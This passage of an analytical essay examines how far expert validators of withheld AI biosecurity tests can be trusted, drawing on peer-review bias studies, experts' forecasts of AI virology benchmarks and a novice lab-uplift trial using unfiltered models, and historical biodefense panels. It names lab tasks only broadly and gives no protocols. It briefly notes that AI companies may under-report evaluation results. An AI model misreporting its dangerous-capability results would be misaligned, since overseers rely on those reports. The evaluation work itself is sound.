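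where *Q* is quality and *R* is 1 if an influential reviewer is close to the applicant and 0 otherwise. Bias appears in *c*, a bonus that doesn't depend on quality. Knowledge appears in *d*, which makes funding depend more strongly on quality when the reviewer is close. For example, suppose distant reviewers fund 20% of weak applications and 30% of strong ones. Pure bias might change those figures to 25% and 35%, while pure knowledge might change them to 15% and 35%.

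Li found that reviewers close to an applicant were both better informed and biased in the applicant's favor. Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1% in the draft and 2.2% in the published version. The draft's figure was equivalent to the effect of improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. The benefit of the reviewers' knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimated that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%.

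That estimate relies on citations, which come from the same scientific community as the reviewers. If a field cites its established members too generously, a committee that favours them will seem to have good judgment. Li acknowledges that this would lead her to underestimate bias. A test's owner would have the same problem if they checked a validator's verdicts against a textbook that the validator's colleagues wrote.

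### Reviewers asked only whether the work is valid

Grant reviewers predict which research will succeed, whereas validators judge whether something is correct. Reviewers for the journal *PLOS ONE* are a closer comparison, because the journal asks them to judge only whether finished research is scientifically valid, not whether it is important. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) studied the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted there in 2011 and 2012.

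The researchers measured closeness by co-authorship. A reviewer who had ever published with one of the manuscript's authors was one step away, a co-author of a co-author was two steps away, and everyone else was at least three. Reviewers rated each manuscript from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept).

Among reviewers of the same manuscript, each step closer to the author added about 0.11 points to the score. Comparing reviewers this way keeps the quality of the manuscripts from distorting the result. Without this comparison, the figure was about twice as large, so roughly half of the apparent favouritism came from which manuscripts the close reviewers received. In a separate model, the estimated chance of recommending rejection was 7.1% for former co-authors and 20.4% for the most distant reviewers.

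Teplitskiy and colleagues think shared scientific views explain this at least as much as favours between friends do. *PLOS ONE* accepts about 70% of submissions and has no fixed number of places, so a reviewer gains little by helping a friend. Reviewers two steps away, who had little personal reason to help, still scored manuscripts about 0.09 points higher than reviewers further away. People who publish in the same circles tend to trust the same methods. Teplitskiy and colleagues call these circles schools of thought, and describe their argument as suggestive, not conclusive.

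If they are right, barring an author's recent collaborators from reviewing will remove only part of the problem. Those collaborators' other collaborators may well share the belief behind a wrong answer key, and they would approve it in good faith.

The study can't show whether close reviewers overlooked faults or distant ones rejected sound work because they distrusted an unfamiliar method. Closeness explained less than 1% of the variation in verdicts on the same manuscript, so most of the reviewers' disagreement had other causes. Their first-round agreement was only 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

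But even a small bias matters if many reviewers share it. The gap between former co-authors and the most distant reviewers was 0.23 points, while individual first-round scores had a standard deviation of 0.86. If all of that spread were independent noise, averaging three reviewers would reduce it to about 0.50, still much larger than the gap. Averaging fourteen would reduce it to 0.23, and with more reviewers than that, the shared bias would be the larger problem. The same applies when three validators check hundreds of items, because their random errors partly cancel out over the whole test but a shared bias does not.

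### Experts who were harder on their own subject

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, got the opposite result from an experiment at an American medical school. They collected 150 short proposals for research on diseases of the hormone system and recruited 142 accomplished researchers from the school to score them. Each researcher scored a random set of 15 proposals from 1 to 10, giving 2,130 scores. The researchers worked alone, and they and the proposal writers didn't know each other's identities.

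Boudreau and colleagues measured the distance between an evaluator and a proposal by comparing the standard keywords that librarians use to index medical research. Each proposal went to about 14 randomly assigned evaluators, so the researchers could attribute differences in scores to distance instead of quality. After adjusting for how generous each evaluator was overall, the closest evaluators gave scores 0.86 points lower than the most distant ones, or about half a standard deviation of the remaining variation.

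Boudreau and colleagues had no measure of the proposals' true quality, so they distinguished bias from knowledge by the pattern each would produce. If distant evaluators were merely less certain, their scores should have been more scattered, but they weren't. If evaluators were protecting their own interests, the effect should have been concentrated among certain people or in work very close to their own, but it grew steadily with distance and didn't differ significantly by seniority or gender. They concluded that experts notice more in a proposal, and that much of what they notice is faults.

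That is plausible, but a strict reviewer isn't necessarily an accurate one. An expert might find real problems that others miss, or might just hold familiar work to a higher standard. The difference matters a lot for validators, because if one objection is enough to remove an item, an expert who is merely strict will remove sound items too.

Highly novel proposals also received lower scores. This finding is weaker because researchers can't assign novelty at random and the analysis covered only 689 of the scores. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the effect. Boudreau and colleagues think evaluators misjudge ideas outside the established framework, though they can't rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average. If validators react the same way, correct items about unusual techniques are more likely to fail review.

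| | Li | Teplitskiy and colleagues | Boudreau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers judged | Grant applications | Validity of finished research | Short research proposals |
| What made a reviewer close | Had cited the applicant | Links through co-authored papers | Had published on similar topics |
| Did reviewers know whose work it was? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effect of closeness on verdicts | More favourable and better informed | More favourable | Less favourable |

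Reviewers may be stricter about subjects they know and kinder to authors they know, which would fit all three results. Another possible explanation is rivalry between schools within a topic. Two virologists may study the same virus but distrust each other's methods, and they would count as close by keywords even if they had never written a paper together. Boudreau and colleagues also point out that NIH committees discuss applications openly, while their own evaluators worked alone. None of the studies tested these explanations against each other.

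Other evidence on strictness is mixed. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) cites Gallo and colleagues' study of 1,044 grant reviewers, in which those who rated themselves more expert were harsher. The paper's own sample was about a sixth as large, and the difference there was marginal.

SecureBio used double-blind review for VCT, but this can't do much about shared views, because a validator can recognise a familiar way of solving a problem and find it convincing without knowing who wrote the question.

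### When nobody without a connection is left

Li's results show why excluding a validator who has a conflict of interest can backfire. Suppose a specialist notices 80% of wrong keys and a scientist from a neighbouring field notices 40%, but the specialist has worked with the item's author and keeps quiet about some of the errors. An owner who can have only one of them should still choose the specialist, unless the specialist keeps quiet about more than half of the errors she notices.

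The *PLOS ONE* figures make a loss of half hard to dismiss. Former co-authors recommended rejection only about a third as often as the most distant reviewers did. Some of the distant reviewers' extra rejections were presumably mistaken, so the loss from using a friendly reviewer was probably smaller than this gap suggests, though nobody knows by how much.

In a small pool, the owner may not be able to choose unconnected validators. In the earlier worked example, only four people could judge a given item. If one of them wrote it and each of the other three has a 60% chance of a connection to the author or the test's maker, the owner will find at least two unconnected validators only 35% of the time and none 22% of the time. These figures assume that the connections are independent. In practice, people who trained together will often all be connected or all be unconnected, which makes finding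 none more likely.

*When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), an essay based on a practitioner's observations, argues that strict conflict-of-interest rules in specialised fields push funding panels towards reviewers who are far from the subject, and that these reviewers then rely on surface signals such as polish and prestige. A validator who lacks expertise in an item's subject could do the same, approving the item because its author's reasons are well written and cite good journals. That approval would be nearly worthless as a check on the item, even if the validator had no conflict of interest.

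In Li's theoretical model, a reviewer privately judges an application's quality and recommends it if the quality is high enough, but sets a lower bar for work in their own area. The committee can't observe the quality itself. If the reviewer's bias is small, the committee does better by following the recommendation, because it still carries information. Above a certain level of bias, the committee does best to ignore the reviewer. Applied to validators, this means that a connected expert's approval of an answer key is informative only if the expert would have objected to a bad enough key.

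An owner can also pair the connected specialist with an outsider, for the same reason that a theorist and a bench scientist make a better pair than two theorists. The outsider will need to see the reasoning behind the answer key and may have to ask naive questions.

### The same names in AI biosecurity

Public author lists and acknowledgements show how much AI biosecurity depends on a few people. Ho and Berg, who rated VCT above the two other most common biology tests, thank eleven people for feedback on their review. The eleven include Jasper Götting, lead author on the paper that introduced VCT, and Luca Righetti and Seth Donoughe, two of the 13 people who wrote *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). That study asked experts how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic.

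This is normal academic practice and not evidence of misconduct. The makers of a test are the best people to catch factual errors about it, and thanking them by name lets readers take the connection into account. Ho and Berg also give reasons for their rating that anyone can assess. They argue that VCT targets practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, while part of a rival test asks models to spot errors that its makers inserted into published laboratory instructions. They add that a real attacker could read the correct version. Their doubts about what high scores mean applied to VCT too.

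The overlap gives a very rough estimate of the field's size. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. If the 13 authors and the 11 people thanked were two random catches with two people in common, the field would have about 13 × 11 / 2, or 72, members. This figure is unreliable, because it would double with only one person in common and because some people on the lists mainly study forecasting or AI in general. But two random lists of this length from a field of 1,000 would share only 0.14 people on average. Either the field is small or its members tend to consult people they know, and both would make it harder for an owner to find independent validators.

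Organisations can also have more than one role, as SecureBio did when it wrote VCT and used it to assess GPT-5.5. Ho and Berg name SecureBio among the third parties whose evaluations may deserve more trust than the AI companies' own, because the companies have an incentive to under-report. This is a good reason to prefer SecureBio's measurement of a model, but an assessor independent of the company can still have a stake in the answer key.

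Readers can trace these connections in research papers, which list names, but not in a withheld test whose owner keeps the validators anonymous. The owner may have good security reasons for doing so, but could still publish, for each item, how many validators had written other items for the test, worked for its maker or published with the item's author.

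## Biosecurity experts' forecasts compared with what happened

Outsiders usually have nothing to score validators' approval of a withheld test question against, but they can score a forecast once the outcome is known. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two surveys in which biosecurity experts made predictions about AI and biology that could soon be checked against what happened.

### A milestone expected after 2030

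For the first survey, published in 2025, Williams and colleagues recruited 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Most had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work, so the experts probably resemble the pool of validators fairly closely.

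The median respondent expected that no AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on VCT, the troubleshooting test, until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, months after the survey.

The generalists made the same mistake as the biologists. Both groups may have relied on the same public impressions of what AI could do, and those impressions were probably already out of date. According to SecureBio, models had begun to outscore human virologists on the test in February 2024, so anyone who put the milestone after 2030 was probably wrong about existing models as well as the speed of progress.

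Virologists also wrote the answer key used to score the test. The forecasters predicted a test score, so their forecasts were wrong even if the key contains errors. But if o3 shared some of the key's errors, the forecasters underestimated its real skill by less than the score suggests.

### Predicting what 153 novices could do

The second survey concerned people doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The organisers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without their safety filters.

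The main measure was how many people completed three tasks without being taught how: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Five of the 76 people without AI completed all three, as did four of the 77 with it.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups.

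| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Trial planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' error is far too large to be due to chance, even in a small trial. If 30% of such novices could succeed without AI, five or fewer successes among 76 would occur less than once in a million trials. Dropouts don't explain the error either. The organisers counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, but excluding them would raise the two success rates to at most 7.8% and 6.3%.

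The evidence that virologists did worse than the other forecasters is weaker. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the differences between them were noisy. They report p-values, which give the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups didn't really differ. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05.

| Comparison | Forecast | Medians | p-value |
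|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists and everyone else | Without AI | 30% and 10% | 0.179 |
| Virologists and everyone else | With AI | 40% and 20% | 0.065 |
| Superforecasters and all experts | Without AI | 8.2% and 20% | 0.727 |
| Superforecasters and all experts | With AI | 16.2% and 40% | 0.239 |

None of the four meets that standard. However, the tests compare averages, while the published forecasts are medians, so a few extreme answers could hide a difference between typical members of the groups. Parry and colleagues also drew many random samples from their respondents to see how easily the ranking would change. In more than 75% of the samples, superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. That makes the ranking likely but leaves a fair chance that another 77 people would have produced a different one.

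### Novices or AI

The virologists' median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by about a third, from 30% to 40%. This may have been a reasonable guess. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on the three main tasks about 1.3 times as likely. The estimate is very uncertain (95% range 0.69 to 2.35), but it suggests that the virologists' big mistake was expecting novices to do well even without AI.

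The superforecasters made a different error. Their forecast of 8% for novices without AI was close to the result, but their 16% for novices with AI was too high. If the true rate were 16%, four or fewer successes among 77 novices would occur in only about one in 280 trials.

The trial gives better evidence about novices than about the effect of AI. Nine successes are too few to measure a difference between the two groups, and the p-value for the main comparison was 0.759. The organisers calculated that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did get further on average, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the organisers tracked.

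The two surveys don't support calling biosecurity experts alarmist or complacent, because the experts erred in opposite directions. In 2025, they underestimated how well models would do on a virology test. In the later survey, they overestimated how well novices would do in a laboratory, with or without a model.

The first surprise may have contributed to the second. By the time of the later survey, models had already beaten virologists on written tests. o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to an account by one of the people who ran the trial, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). Forecasters who had just seen models do better than expected may have assumed that the same skill would carry over to laboratory work. Neither survey tested this explanation, and it wouldn't explain why the virologists were so optimistic about novices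 without AI.

### Do experts forget how hard their skills are?

One possible cause is what psychologists call the curse of knowledge, in which people who know something overestimate how many others know it. In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, participants studied trivia questions and then estimated what percentage of novices would know the answers, and their own knowledge consistently distorted their estimates. A virologist who has assembled DNA hundreds of times might similarly struggle to imagine not knowing where to start.

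A simple model treats the expert's forecast as a mixture of what experts can do and what novices can do:

forecast = *w* × (expert success rate) + (1 − *w*) × (novice success rate)

A *w* of 0 means the expert judges novices perfectly, and a *w* of 1 means the expert expects novices to do as well as experts. Suppose 90% of virologists would complete the three tasks (an invented figure). If they forecast 30% for novices and the true figure is 6.6%, *w* is 0.28, which means their forecast is a little over a quarter of the way from the novices' true rate to the virologists' own.

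The model also predicts that experts will overrate novices on every task at which experts are better, but one result doesn't fit. Hong and colleagues report that novices found cell culture much easier than the planners had anticipated. The planners had expected difficulty because people traditionally learn sterile technique, and how to recognise healthy cells, from a mentor, yet 55% of the people without AI managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were harder than the planners' expert advisers and pilot tests had suggested. The experts therefore seem to have misjudged which skills are hard, and simple forgetfulness doesn't explain that.

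Scientists with long laboratory experience still disagree that basic skills are much of a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory work at SecureBio. They argue that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. The cell-culture result supports their claim about manual techniques. Some of their other evidence is less convincing. For example, they cite the 7,500 students who enter a yearly contest in engineering organisms, but those students presumably have teachers, and the trial's novices had none.

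The novices' lack of manual skill was only part of why they failed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, even on steps that people could do entirely at a computer. Forecasters who expected AI to help more may therefore have misjudged both the mid-2025 models and the novices.

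Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. After learning the trial's results, Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If the models' bad advice was a large part of the problem, those forecasts may be too low, which would mean the same community had underestimated AI progress again.

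### Estimates that differ by a factor of 200

The forecasters seem to share errors on the questions covered so far, but their estimates of the risk of an outbreak varied widely. Parry and colleagues asked for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% (one in 20,000) to 1% (one in 100).

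The 77 people included 30 superforecasters, so not all of this disagreement is among experts. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier tournament generally gave lower estimates of catastrophic biological risk than biorisk experts did, although the two groups' estimates for natural pathogens were close (1% and 0.85%).

The range of outbreak risk estimates was only slightly narrower among the 15 people who predicted the trial best. Their median estimate was 0.18%, and the middle half ran from 0.01% to 0.725%.

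In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, the same as in the earlier survey. This match is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the first figure was already public when the second survey began, and medians can match even when individual answers vary widely.

Experts in the 2025 survey said that the risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on VCT. AI then did so, but the median in the next survey was again 0.3%. This suggests caution about using the 1.5% figure to decide how much a high test score matters. It doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because different people answered the two surveys and the definitions of an outbreak differed slightly.

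Three months after the second survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2% and the spread narrowed considerably. Some of that narrowing may reflect what they learned from the trial, and some may just come from seeing each other's estimates, as happened in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment in Zurich.

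It will be very hard to find out which estimate was right. A 2028 without such an outbreak is only about 1% more likely under the 0.005% estimate than under the 1% estimate. At that rate, it would take around 300 years without an outbreak to favour the lower estimate by 20 to one, while a single outbreak would favour the higher one by 200 to one.

### The Lugar survey of 2005

Twenty years earlier, Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked 132 security experts about the risks of nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. Eighty-five replied. Their median probability for a major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths was 10% within five years and 20% within ten. The ten-year answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

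No such attack had occurred by 2024, when Booker, Baxter and Scouras reviewed the survey in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* and described the experts' predictive ability as poor. That is clearly true of anyone who answered 100%, but we can't tell from the biological question alone whether the median was wrong, because a 20% risk leaves an 80% chance of no attack in the decade.

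The four kinds of attack together are a better test of the forecasts. Lugar's report put the combined risk at up to 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues could not work out where these numbers came from, but the survey's medians imply similar figures, 48% and 67%, if the four risks are independent. That would make the chance of no attack of any kind about 33% over one decade and 11% over two. The absence of any such attack is therefore moderate evidence that the typical estimate was too high, though weaker evidence if the four risks tend to rise and fall together.

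Booker and colleagues also make more basic criticisms of the survey. Lugar and his staff chose people they knew, and nobody recorded the respondents' reasoning. Suspiciously many answers fell between 50% and 59%, possibly because people who had no idea wrote 50%. Lugar himself warned that the survey was not a scientific poll. Even so, 105 of the 119 later documents that Booker and colleagues found cited it without rejecting its methods or results. Ninety-four documents quoted specific figures, but only 14 of those mentioned how widely the answers varied.

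Some of the survey's critics suspected that security experts exaggerate threats, because the people most worried about a danger are the most likely to make a career of it. The same could be true of the people who validate dangerous biology questions. But worried experts don't always overestimate the danger. In their forecasts for VCT, they predicted a later date than the actual one.

### From forecasting to checking answers

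A virologist who wrongly expects 30% of novices to succeed may still know exactly why a cell culture has died. Predicting the trial's results required judging how undergraduates learn, how many would give up and how useful a chatbot would be. Superforecasters seem to have been better at this than virologists, but that doesn't qualify them to check a virology answer key.

Forecasts also depend on luck and on information that nobody has yet, so 68 people can reason carefully and independently and still all be surprised by the same event. If 68 virologists approve the same wrong answer key, their agreement is stronger evidence of a shared mistake in their knowledge, because they could have found the correct answer. There have also been few events to learn from. Parry and colleagues could score 12 questions, but an unusually weak or strong group of novices could affect many of the answers at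 once.

The forecasts bear more directly on whether an item matters for risk. To decide that, a validator has to judge whether a novice would get stuck at a certain step and whether a model's answer would get them past it. Forecasters got similar questions wrong about the trial, and the planners' surprise over cell culture suggests that experts can err in both directions. A panel may therefore be less reliable when it unanimously calls a step a serious obstacle for beginners than when it agrees on what went wrong in an experiment.

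## Cases from closed biodefense panels

Governments often ask small groups of trusted scientists to judge biological evidence that others are not allowed to see. These panels resemble the pool of validators more closely than the forecasters did, because their members need permission as well as expertise and the public usually learns only the verdict. In some cases, later evidence showed whether the verdict was right.

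### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two research teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* reporting that they had changed H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands led one team, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the other. Before the papers were published, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether publishing them would be dangerous.

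The board could read the manuscripts, which most flu researchers could not. It recommended publishing the general findings without the details needed to repeat the work. The board explained its recommendation and described itself as unanimous in a January 2012 statement, listed in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Appendix B* (2013).

In February, the two teams presented unpublished data and clarified their results at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting. They then revised their papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board met behind closed doors on 29 and 30 March, read the new versions, questioned both scientists and heard a classified briefing. The board now unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some corrections.

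The reversal does not prove that the first verdict was a mistake, because the board was judging different texts. But the viruses in the two laboratories were the same as in the autumn, and only the board's knowledge of them had changed. According to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets.

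Members disagreed about a fact even when they had the revised paper. The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air. The minority thought the altered viruses appeared to be as pathogenic as the original strain. The paper published in *Science* suggests how both groups could find support in the same data. Ferrets that caught the virus through the air survived, while those that received a high dose into the windpipe died.

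If this question has one right answer and the 18 members voted for what they believed it was, at least six of them were wrong. Outsiders could not have inferred any such error from the unanimous vote a few months earlier.

Nobody can tell whether the decision to publish was right. No attack based on either paper is publicly known, but that would also be likely if the minority had been right and the risk had been small but real. A wider group does seem to have helped establish the facts. The WHO meeting brought out data and clarifications that the board lacked when it first voted, and a similar meeting could have taken place before that vote.

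### No site visits

Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess biological threats, interviewed people involved in the dispute. In her 2014 policy brief for International Security, *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science*, she reports that the board concentrated on the content of the manuscripts. Its members talked to Fouchier and Kawaoka but did not visit the laboratories or interview in depth the researchers who had done the experiments over several years. Vogel argues that the board therefore couldn't assess the tacit knowledge behind the experiments, and so couldn't judge whether a terrorist group could repeat them.

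This is a good criticism of the method, though it doesn't show that a visit would have changed the verdict. A visit might have revealed that the work depended on a technician's years of practice, which would have made publication look safer, but it might equally have revealed that a competent student could do it. Like the board, validators who review a withheld item about a laboratory technique usually have only a written description of the work.

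Vogel also found that the intelligence units responsible for biological threats had no access to the manuscripts or the board's discussions until after the first verdict. The board's list of government representatives, *Ex Officios Roster March2012 Revised* (2012), includes two intelligence officials, one of them a deputy director for biological threats. This doesn't contradict her, because the roster dates from the second review, and an official's seat on the board wouldn't necessarily give analysts in that official's agency access to the board's materials.

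### A dispute about who advised the board

Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that its staff had planned the March meeting in a way that favoured publication. His letter leaked, and CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's research centre publishes, summarised it in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012).

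His most relevant charge was that the experts who told the board how easily others could copy the experiments did the same kind of research themselves, so the board's decision would affect their own work. He wanted advice from specialists with no stake in the decision. He also said that nobody involved in frontline monitoring of bird flu had spoken, although supporters of publication claimed the data would help such monitoring.

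Amy Patterson, the NIH official Osterholm had written to, rejected his charges in a letter, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She said that the board's members were themselves impartial experts, that officials from the WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had covered monitoring, and that he had not commented on the draft agenda when she sent it to him.

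The two also disagreed about the classified briefing. Osterholm called it one of the most incomplete and useless he had ever heard. Patterson said many members had told her it was thorough and helpful. Outsiders can't read the briefing to decide who was right, though they can check whether someone replied to an email about an agenda.

As with Li's grant reviewers, the people with a stake were probably also the best informed. Excluding every scientist who altered flu viruses would have left the board without most of the direct experience available.

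### Two trailers in northern Iraq

In April and May 2003, shortly after the invasion of Iraq, Kurdish and American forces found two trailers fitted with tanks, pipes and compressors. US intelligence agencies had expected something similar because an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball had told German intelligence that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile plants, and the Germans had passed on his reports. American analysts had almost no direct contact with him before the war.

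Two teams of military experts who examined the trailers early on concluded that they were weapons laboratories. A third team, of nine American and British civilian specialists, then inspected them for the Pentagon. Joby Warrick reported in the *Washington Post* in 2006 that the nine unanimously concluded that the trailers had nothing to do with biological weapons, and sent their findings to Washington on 27 May in a report that remained secret. The next day, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency published a paper calling the trailers the strongest evidence yet that Iraq had been hiding a biological weapons programme.

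Later investigations supported the nine. In 2004, the Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for weapons after the invasion, concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen, which the Iraqi army used to fill weather balloons. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that Curveball had invented his story and that nearly all the agencies' information about mobile plants had come from him. He admitted the lie publicly in 2011.

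The agencies' agreement before the war was therefore little stronger as evidence than Curveball's word alone. The analysts were like the jurors in Dietrich and List's model, who all see the same misleading evidence. More biologists reading Curveball's reports might have noticed technical oddities, but the agencies most needed someone who could question him.

The trailer case also shows that a closed panel can be right while its sponsor tells the public the opposite. Permission to publish would have helped much more than a wider panel, since the nine members already had the right answer. An NDA could likewise keep validators' objections from the public.

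### Anthrax specialists and the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI had no anthrax laboratory, so it needed help from the few scientists who worked with the bacterium. Many of them were at the US Army's main infectious-disease laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, which examined the powder.

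Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher, was one of these scientists. He analysed powder from one of the letters, advised investigators and supplied samples of his own bacteria for comparison. The FBI later suspected him. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing charges, and in 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that he had acted alone. No court tested that conclusion, and some of his former colleagues reject it.

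The anthrax letters the FBI was investigating contained the Ames strain, which only about twenty laboratories were known to hold. The people best able to explain the evidence were therefore among those with the easiest access to it. The FBI could not exclude every potential suspect from its advisers without losing much of the expertise.

The early examiners got some important facts right, including the strain, but were less reliable about the powder. After seeing microscope images and hearing that the powder contained silicon, Peter Jahrling, a senior virologist at Fort Detrick, told White House officials that someone seemed to have treated the spores with an additive. This suggested a sophisticated weapons programme. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories later found the silicon inside the spores' coats, where it can build up naturally as the spores form. Jahrling told the *Los Angeles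 Times* in 2008 that he had made an honest mistake.

He was an eminent scientist with the necessary access, but he specialized in viruses, and the question was about the fine structure of bacterial spores. Sandia's microscopists had less experience with dangerous pathogens but more with the relevant instrument. In this case, a slightly wider group with different skills corrected the error.

The FBI's main scientific evidence against Ivins was genetic. Its scientists found four distinctive mutations in the letter spores and looked for them in more than 1,000 samples from laboratories that held the Ames strain. Eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced each to a flask in Ivins's care. In 2011, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed this work at the FBI's request. It found the results consistent with an origin in that flask but concluded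 the science alone could not prove it. One reason was that the FBI had not adequately explored whether the same mutations could arise separately in another culture.

The committee also found no evidence that anyone had added silicon to help the spores disperse, although it couldn't explain the high silicon content of one letter. It did not assess Ivins's guilt, which depended on other evidence as well. Its review, which came a year after the case had closed, shows that a wider group can help assess evidence even when it can't settle the main question. The committee accepted much of the laboratory work but judged that one inference from it deserved less confidence than the Justice Department had given it.

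In 2002, Ivins sent the FBI a sample in the wrong kind of tube, and the FBI's repository destroyed it. A second sample from him tested negative for the mutations. But Paul Keim, a geneticist at Northern Arizona University, had kept a duplicate of the first sample, which later tested positive. Investigators could recover this evidence only because a laboratory outside the Army happened to have a copy.

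### Sverdlovsk

A fourth case favours the closed group. In April 1979, anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, which had a military microbiology facility. Soviet officials attributed the outbreak to meat from infected animals. American intelligence agencies suspected that the facility had released spores into the air.

The agencies had satellite photographs, intercepted communications and reports from émigrés, most of which outside scientists couldn't see. But the division was not simply between insiders and outsiders. In 1980, the CIA let Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who opposed biological weapons, examine some of its evidence. He found the Soviet explanation plausible and thought the evidence did not rule it out. In 1988, Soviet doctors presented details of the cases in the United States. Meselson again found their account plausible, as did several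 other prominent scientists.

Fieldwork settled the matter. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed and President Boris Yeltsin blamed the military, Meselson led a team to the city. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from the authorities. These showed that the victims had breathed in the spores. The team also interviewed families and mapped victims' daytime locations. Meselson and his colleagues reported in *Science* in 1994 that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military facility, and that farm animals had died further along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on one day shortly before the outbreak.

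The agencies were right about the cause, but some early reports put the number of deaths in the hundreds or higher, while Meselson's team identified 66. The agencies were reliable because they had several kinds of evidence, at least some of which did not come from the Soviet government, and not because people within them agreed.

Inviting more scientists to the 1988 presentations would not have helped much, because they would all have heard the same false account. Most of the outside scientists had no access to the city or to the intelligence, and the material they could examine came mainly from officials with a reason to mislead them. By 1992, outside scientists had gained access to the site, the tissue and the witnesses. Meselson took part in both the mistake and its correction, which also suggests that the problem was the evidence and not the scientists' competence.

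### The Biological Sciences Experts Group

US intelligence agencies have since set up a permanent panel of their own. An internal paper, probably from 2006, described plans for a Biological Sciences Experts Group of 12 scientists from outside the government, supported by a larger network of specialists. Aftergood (2010) reports in *Experts Advise IC on Classified Biosecurity Activities* that the group was to help agencies design experiments, interpret results and make other technical assessments of biological threats. It was not supposed to collect intelligence or write intelligence reports.

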